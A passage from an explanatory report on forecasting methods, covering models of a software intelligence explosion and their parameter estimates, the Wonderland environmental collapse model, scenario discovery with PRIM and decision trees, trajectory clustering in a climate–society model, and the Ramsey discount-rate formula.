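If a fixed number of people do the research, the percentage growth rate of S falls as S rises, provided b is positive. If AI instead does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. Substituting S for R gives dS/dt = S^(1+a−b), which is the small growth equation with k = a − b. Each time S doubles, its percentage growth rate is multiplied by 2^(a−b), so the next doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only if a is larger than b, that is, if r = a/b exceeds 1.

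The value of r determines whether successive doublings take more or less time, but not how quickly that time changes. With b at 0.5 and a at 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. With b at 0.1 and a at 0.12, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 1.4% less time.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that S measures efficiency, so a model in which only S rises describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but leaves out any increase in how intelligent the AIs are. He suggests treating such a model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. The bound holds only if the model is right about everything else that research requires.

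### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past growth rates. When software efficiency (S) and research effort (R) both grow at constant rates, S^(−b)·R^a must stay constant, so b times the growth rate of S equals a times the growth rate of R. The growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R is therefore r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

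In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from this type of evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Later estimates are consistent with this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, but cautions that the data are limited and the models stylised.

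The estimates depend heavily on how fast software has improved, which nobody observes directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year. They list studies whose estimates of annual growth in software efficiency range from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 10. Dividing the logarithm of each factor by the logarithm of 3 gives the r it implies.

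| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied r, if research effort triples yearly |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models, initial training only) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (the largest models, initial training only) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training only) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all methods) | 2.1 |

Published estimates of this input thus fall on both sides of the threshold. The estimates also depend on what counts as research effort. Companies' computing power for experiments grew along with their staff, so an analyst who counts only staff will credit staff with progress that partly came from extra chips, and will overestimate r.

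*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) draws uncertain settings at random and simulates how fast and how far such an explosion might go. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson and Houlden based r mainly on trends in the falling amount of computing power AI needs to reach a given performance, then raised the estimates to account for new abilities AI gains with the same computing power. The AI Futures group objects that this approach converts every improvement into a number of extra workers working in parallel, which the group considers an unnatural way to measure better research judgement.

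### When more researchers don't help

So far, R has grown in proportion to S. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a larger AI workforce does not bring more chips with it. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights on computing power K and labour L, the standard formula for research effort is

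F = (½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but its limit as σ approaches 1 is √(K·L). In the table, K and L both start at 1, so F is also 1, and then only labour increases.

| σ | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

A hundredfold increase in researchers only doubles research effort at σ = 0.5, because everyone is waiting for experiments. It raises research effort thirtyfold at σ = 2, because researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing and designing them better.

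Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this affects the condition for explosive growth. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2, because only half of any growth in labour feeds through to research effort. Ho and Whitfill's estimates would then all be below the threshold if they measure the return to labour and computing power together. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can accelerate without limit only if b is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative b fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

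The threshold at σ = 1 concerns what happens in the very long run. At 0.9 there is a ceiling, but research effort can grow more than 500-fold before reaching it. Grouping 0.9 with 0.5 because both are below 1 would hide a large difference in what people alive at the time would experience.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The value of σ is above 1 if a company responds to a 1% change in relative prices by changing its ratio of computing power to staff by more than 1%. Their first estimate was 2.58. Their second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Since those models keep growing, each experiment got more expensive relative to wages even though computing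 power got cheaper. This specification gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two regressions use data from the same companies and years but give opposite answers because they make different assumptions about whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Neither regression can establish which assumption is right. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly concludes that the limited data suggest software alone cannot cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do.

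The estimates are also shaky. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing power, the first specification's estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this change moves the estimate below the threshold of 1, although 0.89 is not statistically distinguishable from 1. They also had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Getting that fraction wrong would matter little if the true fraction stayed constant, but they warn that if it changed over time, the second specification could be badly wrong, because it would have treated a changing number of experiments as constant.

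Work that only people can do could also hold back research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many complementary tasks and separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on tasks AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that people still have to do. If σ between tasks is 0.5, AI labour on its own tasks is unlimited and people still have to do half the tasks, research can go at most four times as fast as it would with people alone. If people have to do only a tenth of the tasks, the limit is a hundred times. Greater capability therefore raises the limit, whereas greater efficiency can only bring research closer to it. The model leaves out shortages of computing power, so it does not resolve the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two specifications.

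### Whether the loop sustains itself now

Cunningham and colleagues test the condition against current data. They call growth self-sustaining if the growth rate of software efficiency rises as efficiency rises, with staff and chips held constant. To check this, they multiply r by the gain in AI capability from better software and by the gain in research effort from better AI. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates. If it is below 1, the loop still adds to progress, but its effect fades unless staff or chips are added.

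They set r to 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which requires an increase of roughly 15% per point. They compare this threshold with Anthropic's progress since February 2025, when the company released its first coding agent. Its models have since gained 16 points, and its staff report working about four times as fast with AI, an increase of about 9% per point. At the threshold rate, research would have become nearly twelve times as productive over those 16 points.

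The fourfold figure probably overstates the gain, even if staff judge AI's help correctly. Research also requires chips, so speeding up human tasks raises total research effort by less than it speeds up those tasks. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point.

Changing r can reverse the result. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the required gain drops to about 7% per point, below the 9%. But this calculation combines the fastest estimate of software progress with an inflated estimate of AI's help, so it is weak evidence that an explosion is already under way. Research effort may also have been growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

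An average over 16 points would also not show whether the gain per point had risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged 17% per point, which is above the threshold even with r at 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, and their result does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

A loop that passes the test can later fail it. Suppose training requires two processes whose costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. If each initially accounts for half the cost, making the improvable one a hundred times cheaper cuts the total by just under half, and further improvements save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. The same thing happens when a method is near its limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double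 its speed. New algorithms may also need larger training runs before they work well, in which case progress stalls until companies buy more chips.

Feedback can also come from outside the software, because better AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops can push growth over the threshold even when the software loop falls short, although they expect the economic loops to work more slowly. Holding the number of chips fixed makes the calculation easier but leaves out this possible route to acceleration.

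### An ensemble on both sides

The last stage of the AI Futures Model begins once AI has taken over AI research. The group tested whether better research taste alone, without more chips or better coding, would make each doubling of AI's boost to research faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of runs, the doublings get faster. In 17% of runs, each doubling takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before; the median assumption in the older AI 2027 model was about 0.7.

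If each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first. At a ratio of 0.7, they take 3.2 times as long. If the first doubling took four months, ten would take more than eight years at the first ratio and about thirteen months at the second. Reporting only the 20% median for such an ensemble would hide the fact that more than a third of the runs were of another kind.

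The 38% differs from the model's chance of a rapid rise to superintelligence. In the full simulation, companies keep adding chips and coding still helps, so AI can advance quickly even where research taste alone would not sustain acceleration. With Eli Lifland's settings, the full model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within one year of an Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three. He raised these by hand to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the rest of the economy.

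The new ensemble is less explosive than AI 2027's model largely because of one input, how quickly AI's research taste improves. The group estimated this rate from how fast AI had progressed through the range of human ability on other measures. Nobody has such a record for research taste itself, and the result would reverse if taste improved sufficiently faster than those other skills.

### Infinity and physical limits

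People who forecast hyperbolic growth in AI's abilities usually claim that a hyperbola could describe part of the rise well, until something the equation leaves out starts to dominate. An exponential can likewise describe the early spread of a population that later levels off. Some people conclude that hyperbolic growth cannot be a serious forecast because no physical quantity becomes infinite, but Ord replies that he is not sure anyone in the field expects AI's abilities to reach infinity.

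The objection that growth must reach a limit matters less the further away the limit is. In the small model, suppose A cannot exceed a billion. The run with k = 0.1 reaches that limit in year 87, when the exponential run is still at about 6,000. If the limit is 10, the k = 0.1 run reaches it in year 21 and the exponential run in year 23, so the explosion makes very little difference. The existence of a limit therefore does not rule out an enormous rise before growth stops.

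Evidence about the limit for AI software is poor. For their simulation, Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then had others review the estimates. They call these numbers especially speculative. Discussing the paper, one of them agreed that the real uncertainty was much wider than the range they had sampled, and that a wider range would give more weight to really dramatic explosions. It would also include limits closer than they assumed.

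Ord raises a different difficulty with the equation itself. Raising A to a power is a convenient way to represent faster or slower growth, but other formulas are possible. If A grows in proportion to A·log(A), its percentage growth rate keeps rising and it eventually overtakes every exponential, yet it stays finite at every date. For a growth law f(A), the total time A takes to climb through all values is the integral of 1/f(A), and a singularity requires that time to be finite. It is finite for A^(1+k) with any positive k, but infinite for A·log(A). The sharp jump at k = 0 from exponential growth to a singularity therefore comes partly from considering only powers of A. More general equations also allow an intermediate outcome, in which growth is faster than exponential but A never becomes infinite.

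The time needed to go once around the feedback loop, which Ord calls the generation time, also matters. Each generation of AI has to produce the next, which may involve experiments and a training run. If this always takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, so AI cannot reach an infinite level by then, however much each generation improves on the last. The same happens when a computer calculates the small model in one-year steps. With k at 0.1, A is still finite after 100 years and at every later step, although it keeps growing faster than any exponential. Ord concludes that a singularity is harder to achieve than the economic models suggest, and that a period of accelerating growth would probably end when the generation time cannot get any shorter. Progress up to that point could still be very large.

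### Collapse in Wonderland

Sharp changes in the kind of outcome also occur in models without explosive growth. Kohring, in *Avoiding Chaos in Wonderland*, studied a version of the Wonderland model with one region and 15 parameters. In this model, natural capital represents the state of the environment, from 1 when intact to 0 when ruined. Earlier researchers had concentrated on two scenarios, Dream and Horror, which differ only in the decoupling rate. This is the yearly fall in pollution per unit of output, and it is 4% in Dream and 1% in Horror. In Dream, incomes keep growing and the environment stays healthy indefinitely. Horror looks the same for about 90 years, then natural capital collapses, and the economy and population decline with it.

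Kohring raised the decoupling rate gradually from 1% to 4%, rather than comparing two scenarios, and recorded how long the environment survived. The time to collapse grew without limit as the rate approached about 3.85%, and above that rate no collapse occurred.

The same number follows from the model's equations. At high incomes, births and deaths both settle at 15 per thousand, so population stops growing. Output per person grows by 4% a year if the environment is intact. With a decoupling rate χ, total pollution is therefore multiplied by 1.04·(1 − χ) each year, so it falls only if χ exceeds 1 − 1/1.04, or 3.85%. As with a and b in software research, the threshold lies where two opposing effects, here output growth and decoupling, are equal.

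Short simulations can be misleading close to the threshold. Under Kohring's scaling rule, a decoupling rate of 3.8% would lead to collapse after roughly 4,000 years, so a study that stopped after a century would have grouped that run with Dream.

The collapse is a tipping point within a run that comes after pollution exceeds the critical flow that nature can absorb. The parameters that set the critical flow affect when this happens, but whether pollution ever exceeds it depends on how fast the economy grows relative to decoupling. The economic growth rate gives little warning, because it falls only slowly until natural capital is nearly gone.

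Kohring reports that most of the other parameters change the size of effects but not this general pattern. They can still move the threshold, however. For example, raising the parameter that sets the floor of the birth rate (β1 in the paper) by 5% makes population grow by about 0.3% a year forever, and by the same calculation the threshold rises to 4.1%. Dream, at 4%, would then collapse too, though only after a very long time.

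The chaos appears on the unsustainable side. When the people of Wonderland spend money on cleaning up pollution, the environment can recover after a collapse, and the world goes through cycles of collapse and recovery over thousands of years, never repeating exactly. Kohring estimated the cycles' Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences between runs grow, at about 0.026 a year, so a small difference doubles roughly every 27 years. Someone who had lived through one collapse could be confident that another would come, but could not use the first to predict when.

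How much people spend on clean-up and how early they start affect the amount of chaos but, within reasonable bounds, do not change the threshold. Previous researchers avoided collapse by assuming that clean-up was extremely effective. Kohring considers the effectiveness they assumed unrealistic because it would remove far more pollution than the world initially produces.

A pollution tax can move a run across the threshold by raising the decoupling rate and slowing economic growth. Kohring concludes that a moderate tax is enough and that controlling pollution at its source works better than cleaning it up. But the tax appears to work almost entirely by slowing growth. By the paper's numbers, a run starting from Horror just reaches the threshold at a tax rate of about 5.6%. At that rate, decoupling rises only from 1% to 1.03% a year, while growth in output per person falls from 4% to about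 1%. This result depends on the values assumed for the most a tax can add to decoupling and for how much it slows the economy.

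## Working backwards from outcomes to the settings that produce them

Kohring found Wonderland's threshold by raising a single setting. In larger models, an outcome usually depends on several settings together, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. Scenario discovery means searching an ensemble for the combinations of settings that produce a chosen kind of outcome. The analyst generates the ensemble, labels the runs with that outcome, and looks for simple ranges of settings that contain most of the labelled runs and few others. Sensitivity indices can show which settings matter, but not which values lead to the outcome.

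Analysts call such a set of ranges a box, because the ranges of two settings form a rectangle on a chart. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) gives an invented example of a box, with growth above 0.5 and efficiency below 0.4.

Scenario planners traditionally work forwards. They choose a few driving forces, write a story around each combination, and then ask what would follow. In *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) object that planners who shorten the list of forces this early lose combinations that might have surprised them. In scenario discovery, the analyst first runs the model with all the uncertain settings and then shortens the list.

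The ensemble has to be large enough to contain a fair number of runs that produce the outcome. In *The benefits of exploring a large scenario space for future energy systems*, Frey, Cao and colleagues ran more than 11,000 scenarios for German electricity and estimated that a robust analysis needs well over 100 scenarios. Many analysts choose the settings by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each setting's range into as many equal parts as there are runs and uses every part once. Even a few hundred runs then cover each range evenly, though they don't cover every combination of settings.

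### Coverage and density

Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs end badly, and a box holds 150 runs, 120 of them bad. Coverage is the fraction of all bad runs that lie in the box, here 120/200, or 60%. Density is the fraction of runs in the box that are bad, here 120/150, or 80%. The table compares this box with a looser and a tighter one.

| Box | Runs inside | Bad runs inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
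| All settings | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Loose | 300 | 170 | 85% | 57% |
| Middle | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
| Tight | 80 | 76 | 38% | 95% |

Cutting a slice off a box raises the box's density if bad runs are rarer in the slice than in the whole box. The cut also lowers coverage unless the slice contains no bad runs. Going from the loose box to the middle one removes 150 runs, of which a third are bad. That is well below the loose box's 57%, so density rises, but coverage falls because the cut leaves 50 bad runs outside the box.

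An analyst who wants to account for most of the ways a policy could fail will prefer the loose box, while the tight box is better for identifying settings that nearly always lead to failure. A third criterion is interpretability, which analysts usually measure by counting the settings a box restricts. According to Bryant, the three criteria generally conflict, and no single formula for combining them suits every purpose.

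### The patient rule induction method

Analysts usually find boxes with the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which the statisticians Friedman and Fisher published in 1999 for finding regions of a dataset where some variable is unusually high. In scenario discovery, that variable is 1 for runs with the outcome and 0 for all others, so its average within a box is the box's density.

1. The program starts with a box that contains every run.
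2. It lists the slices it could remove. For a numerical setting, these are the runs with the highest values and those with the lowest, typically 5 or 10% of the box. For a setting with separate options, such as a choice between two growth theories, each option is a slice.
3. It calculates how removing each slice would change the density, and makes the best cut.
4. It repeats this with the smaller box until few runs are left. The sequence of boxes is the peeling trajectory.
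5. It tries adding thin slices back, in case an earlier cut went too far.
6. The analyst compares the coverage, density and number of restricted settings along the trajectory and chooses a box. The analyst can then set its runs aside and search the rest for a second box.

The method is "patient", meaning that each step discards only a small share of the runs, so a poor early cut does limited damage. If each cut removes 10% of the remaining runs, about 22 cuts leave a tenth of the original set.

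This patient approach is harder to follow for settings with separate options, because removing one option can discard many runs at once. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 runs are bad. Removing one option of a three-way setting might discard 400 runs, 40 of them bad, and raise the density of bad runs from 20% to 26.7%. Removing a thin slice of a numerical setting might discard 50 runs, none of them bad, and raise the density to 21.1%. A program that picks the cut with the highest resulting density makes the first cut and loses a fifth of the bad runs. If it instead divides the gain in density by the number of runs removed, it makes the second cut and loses none.

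Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested this correction on 20,000 runs of a model of the European energy system with 46 uncertain inputs, some of them numbers and others options. The corrected program found boxes with better coverage and density. The correction made practically no difference when all the inputs were numerical, so it is most useful to analysts who include competing theories in an ensemble as options.

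### When a renewable energy target becomes expensive

RAND researchers developed scenario discovery in the 2000s. The standard demonstration is Bryant and Lempert's *Thinking inside the box* (2010). They studied a proposal that the United States should get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025, and looked for the conditions under which the cost would be unacceptably high. They used an existing simulation model that calculated costs and greenhouse gas emissions from assumptions about technology and consumers, and varied nine of these assumptions over 882 runs.

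EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a free software package, repeats the analysis on the original data, with small numerical differences from the article. Costs were unacceptable in 89 runs. The final box restricts three of the nine assumptions:

- The supply of cheap biomass is below about 756 million tons, from a range of 450 to 1,000.
- Further biomass, once the cheap supply runs out, costs more than $150 a ton, from a range of $90 to $200.
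- The elasticity of transport demand is between −0.42 and −0.20, from a range of −0.8 to −0.2, so a 10% rise in price reduces demand by at most about 4%.

The target becomes expensive when cheap biomass is scarce, the alternative is expensive too, and drivers keep driving anyway. The box holds 95 runs, 68 of them costly, giving 76% coverage and 72% density. When the program tightened the box as far as it could, the remaining 45 runs were all costly, but coverage fell to 51% and the description grew to six assumptions.

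The program had also restricted a fourth assumption, the cost of producing biofuel, by excluding roughly the lowest tenth of its range. A statistical test showed that chance could easily explain this restriction, so the analyst dropped it. The other three assumptions came up in all ten repetitions of the search on resampled data. The search found no second box among the 21 costly runs outside the first that met the required standard, so about a quarter of the failures have no short explanation.

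The tutorial also applies a decision-tree method, CART (classification and regression trees), to the same runs. CART splits the ensemble in two at the setting and value that best separate costly runs from the others, then splits each part again until the parts are small or nearly uniform. Every run ends up in exactly one part, and the analyst has few decisions to make. But each split can leave much less data for later ones, so the program cannot easily recover from a poor early split, and the description tends to break into many pieces, in this case eight boxes.

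| Description | Runs | Costly runs | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM, final box | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| PRIM, tightest box | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| Tree, best box | 84 | 54 | 61% | 64% |
| Tree, best two boxes together | 130 | 74 | 83% | 57% |

The final PRIM box scores better than the tree's best box on both measures, although the tree's box restricts only two assumptions. The tree's two best boxes start at different biomass prices, $148 where demand responds least to prices and $171 where it responds somewhat more. This suggests that the boundary of the high-cost region is slanted, with more flexible drivers compensating for more expensive biomass. Neither method can draw a slanted boundary directly.

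### Slanted boundaries

The growth equation from the start of this report shows how much a box can miss. Suppose an analyst draws g evenly from 0.05 to 0.15 and k evenly from −0.1 to 0.1, and calls a run fast if A reaches 1,000 within 75 years. About 55% of the runs are fast. The lowest g that produces a fast run is 0.133 at k = −0.1, 0.092 at k = 0 and 0.067 at k = 0.1, so the boundary between fast and slow runs is diagonal on a chart of g against k. The box with g above 0.1 contains 80% of the fast runs (its coverage), and 88% of the runs inside it are fast (its density). A box with no slow runs cannot contain more than about 56% of the fast ones, however many runs the analyst makes.

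One remedy, PCA-PRIM, rotates the axes before peeling, so that the sides of the box follow combinations of settings. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) point out that this makes the result harder to interpret, that the method handles settings chosen from separate options badly, and that one rotation cannot fit a boundary whose direction changes. They tested another remedy, a decision tree called HHCART(D) that can split along slanted lines. They used artificial shapes with known boundaries, each with 10,000 points, and blurred the edges because real models rarely have sharp ones.

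| Method | Tilted rectangle | Barbell |
|---|---|---|
| PRIM | 1 region, coverage 79%, density 80% | 2 regions, coverage 68%, density 93% |
| CART | 3 regions, coverage 70%, density 86% | 4 regions, coverage 77%, density 90% |
| HHCART(D) | 2 regions, coverage 80%, density 84% | 1 region, coverage 88%, density 79% |

ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the method of choice. On the rectangle, however, the slanted tree was slightly better on both measures. Their preference therefore depends mostly on interpretability. PRIM gives one plain box where the tree gives two regions with slanted sides, and PRIM's user can choose from a whole trajectory. They acknowledge that nobody has an agreed measure of interpretability. The test also covered only one slanted method, which tries a limited set of directions at each split and missed the four lines that would have described the rectangle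 exactly.

*A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) also searches for boxes, but it treats the criteria as separate goals and uses an evolutionary algorithm to find the best compromises between them. The method did slightly better than an improved version of PRIM but required a lot of computing.

### How the cut-off and the ranges shape a box

Like the share of runs, coverage and density depend on the cut-off. Suppose a run in the growth example counts as fast only when A reaches 1,000 within 60 years. The density of the box with g above 0.1 then falls from 88% to 60%, which makes the box a poor predictor of fast runs, even though its coverage rises from 80% to 92%.

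The sampled ranges can change the result just as much. Suppose the analyst returns to the 75-year cut-off and extends the range of g up to 0.25. All the additional runs are fast and lie inside the box, so its density rises to 96% and its coverage to 93%. For the same reason, the 72% density of Bryant and Lempert's box describes only the 95 runs that the researchers drew from ranges they had chosen. It is not the chance that the energy target would have been expensive if biomass had been scarce and costly. Bryant listed the relation between sampling and a scenario's significance among the method's open problems.

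### Clustering whole trajectories

Labelling each run yes or no also discards its history. A population of six billion in 2100 could follow a century of slow growth or a peak of ten billion and a collapse, but a cut-off on the final value would label both runs the same. The alternative is to group runs by the shape of their whole path and then identify which settings lead to each group.

A common method is k-means clustering. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, and the program starts with that many typical paths. It assigns each run to the typical path with the smallest sum of squared differences from it across all years. It then replaces each typical path with the average of the runs assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. If the runs include several outputs, the program can scale them so that the output with the largest numbers does not dominate,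 then join their yearly values into one list.

In *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024) extended this approach from one output over time to several. Their example is a model of a fictional protest movement, in which people become active, gain experience and eventually tire, and which may turn violent. Keeping the public safe has no final year in which to measure success, so sorting runs by a cut-off on the last value would make little sense. They cluster the runs on several outputs together, then search for the ranges of settings that produce each cluster. They describe the model as exploratory and not fully validated, so it serves to demonstrate the method rather than to forecast protests.

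Ordinary PRIM can only separate runs in one class from all the others, so with several clusters the analyst has to run it once for each, and the resulting boxes may overlap. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen modified it to separate all the classes in one search. They tried this on 286 runs of a model of the world economy, sorted into five established storylines and a remainder. Separate searches gave a short description of every storyline, but the quality varied. One box held virtually all of its storyline's runs, while another held only 13 of 28. The combined search described some storylines well but gave no clear description of three others. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen recommend using both approaches, along with a decision tree.

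### A model in which climate policy is an outcome

The best-known use of trajectory clustering on a long-range question is in a model of how societies respond to climate change. Most climate projections take future emissions as given. In *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022) instead calculate them from public opinion, politics and technology.

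In their model, people support climate policy, oppose it or are neutral. The balance of opinion moves a carbon price, which reduces emissions, and emissions determine warming. The team collected candidate feedbacks at a four-day workshop, checked them against research in fields from psychology to law, and kept eight.

| Feedback | How it works in the model |
|---|---|
| Conformity of opinion | People move towards the views common among those they know |
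| Perception of climate change | Unusual weather changes support for climate policy |
| Expressive force of law | New policy signals what society approves of and so wins more support |
| Political interests | Past policy creates lobbies for further change, or provokes lobbies against it |
| Credible example | Supporters who change their own behaviour at some cost persuade others more easily |
| Spread of individual behaviour | People copy low-carbon behaviour, and its cost falls as more adopt it |
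| Learning by doing | Clean technology gets cheaper as industry installs more of it |
| Effect of warming on emissions | Each degree changes emissions, with a central estimate of a 3.1% fall |

Few of these strengths are known, so Moore and colleagues used two hindcasts to narrow the settings. In the first, they ran the model 20,000 times from 2013 with random values for nine parameters, and gave more weight to combinations that came close to the opinion polls and carbon prices of nine rich countries up to 2020. Settings fit the data better when supporters and opponents mostly keep apart, opinions change slowly, and the weather has little effect on opinion. The data did less to narrow the settings for how politics responds. In the second, they adjusted two parameters to match an estimate that Sweden's carbon price had cut emissions by 12.5% in 2005. This assumes that other countries face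 costs like Sweden's.

They then ran the model 100,000 times, with each run covering 2020 to 2100. They drew the hindcast parameters from the weighted combinations, and another 11 parameters, most of them about individual behaviour, from ranges that no hindcast had narrowed. Clustering the policy and emissions paths together gave five groups. Warming is measured for 2091–2100 relative to 1880–1910.

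| Cluster | Share of runs | Warming | Settings that mark it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Hardly any; most are near the ensemble's average |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | Opinions spread easily; poorer countries follow rich ones quickly; policy cuts emissions strongly |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Policy cuts emissions weakly and its effect fades soon; little learning by doing |
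| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | People compare the weather only with recent years; opinions spread slowly; politics favours the status quo |
| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | The same three, plus divided social circles, weather interpreted to fit existing views, and strong social norms about individual behaviour |

The technical challenges and delayed recognition pathways end within 0.1 °C of each other, so sorting the runs by final temperature would group them together. Under technical challenges, the carbon price rises much as it does on the modal path but has little effect. Under delayed recognition, the technology may be adequate, but policy becomes strict only gradually after 2040. Research into cheaper technology would address the first problem but do much less about the second.

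All five clusters stay below 3.9 °C, the warming in the model's baseline without climate policy. *How to model society's response to climate change* (Moore, 2022), a summary for general readers, adds that more than 90% of runs warm by 1.8 to 3.0 °C. The paper uses such figures as estimates of likelihood, but counting runs is not enough to justify that.

### Can individual behaviour tip the system?

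Before constraining the settings, Moore and colleagues had looked for tipping points by hand. In one experiment, people who support climate policy also change their own behaviour, for instance by installing rooftop solar panels. These changes have a small direct effect on emissions. Even the lockdowns of 2020, which changed daily life more than any campaign could, temporarily cut global carbon dioxide emissions by only 9 to 17%, while emissions in the baseline almost double by 2100.

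The indirect effect can be decisive. When the researchers set the persuasive power of a good example high enough, supporters who changed their behaviour won over others. The added support led to stricter policy, which made clean technology cheaper, and emissions fell to zero by 2100. When that persuasive power was at or near zero, no amount of individual action led to large cuts. The researchers had fixed the other settings at values chosen to show such a tipping point, and say these values are not necessarily the most likely.

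In the 100,000 runs, the settings for individual behaviour generally did not distinguish one cluster from another, except that the strength of social norms helps to distinguish the smallest cluster. Moore and colleagues conclude that the conditions for tipping are uncommon once the hindcasts have constrained the model. The ensemble suggests that individual behaviour seldom tips this model, although the experiment by hand showed that it can.

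The comparison doesn't establish that the data made tipping rarer. The first experiment used hand-picked settings and the second used random ones, so tipping might have been just as rare in a random ensemble without any hindcast. The hindcasts also mainly constrained how opinions form and spread, and left most of the behaviour settings unconstrained. The smallest of the five clusters has only 1.8% of the runs, so an even rarer group in which individual behaviour was decisive could easily disappear into a larger one.

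### What the five clusters leave open

Moore and colleagues chose five clusters after comparing the results for two to nine. More clusters almost always fit the runs more closely, so they looked for the point where adding clusters began to improve the fit less. Another analyst could reasonably choose four or six, which would change the share of runs in each cluster.

They identified the settings that mark a cluster by comparing its averages with those of the whole ensemble, rather than by searching for boxes. The averages show, for example, that opinions spread unusually easily in the aggressive action runs, but not what fraction of all runs with that feature end up in that cluster. A PRIM search on each cluster would supply that fraction, called the density. The search would probably find little for the modal path, because that cluster contains almost half the runs and has no distinctive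 settings that could define a box.

Every parameter also keeps its value for the whole 80 years of a run, so no simulated country reforms its political institutions. Moore lists further caveats, including the reliance on a single climate model and the scarcity of calibration data. Replacing the climate model changed the median warming of the clusters by at most 0.2 °C. None of the five typical paths meets the most ambitious target, limiting warming to 1.5 °C. This did not surprise Moore and colleagues, because all the published scenarios that meet the target rely on technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air, which their model does not include.

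## Value judgements as settings: the discount rate

The settings of Moore and colleagues' model describe how people, governments and technology behave. Many climate-economy models also have settings for how much one outcome is worth compared with another. The most disputed of these is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a model reduces the value of future costs and benefits. At a rate of 3%, $103 next year counts as much as $100 now. Cutting emissions costs money today and prevents damage for centuries, so an analyst who compares the two has to use a discount rate, since leaving it out is the same as choosing 0%.

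### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually calculate the rate with a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper on saving by Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = δ + η·g

Pure time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which people's well-being counts for less merely because they live later. At 1.5% a year, the well-being of someone living a century from now counts 77% less than that of someone alive today. At 0.1%, it counts about 10% less.

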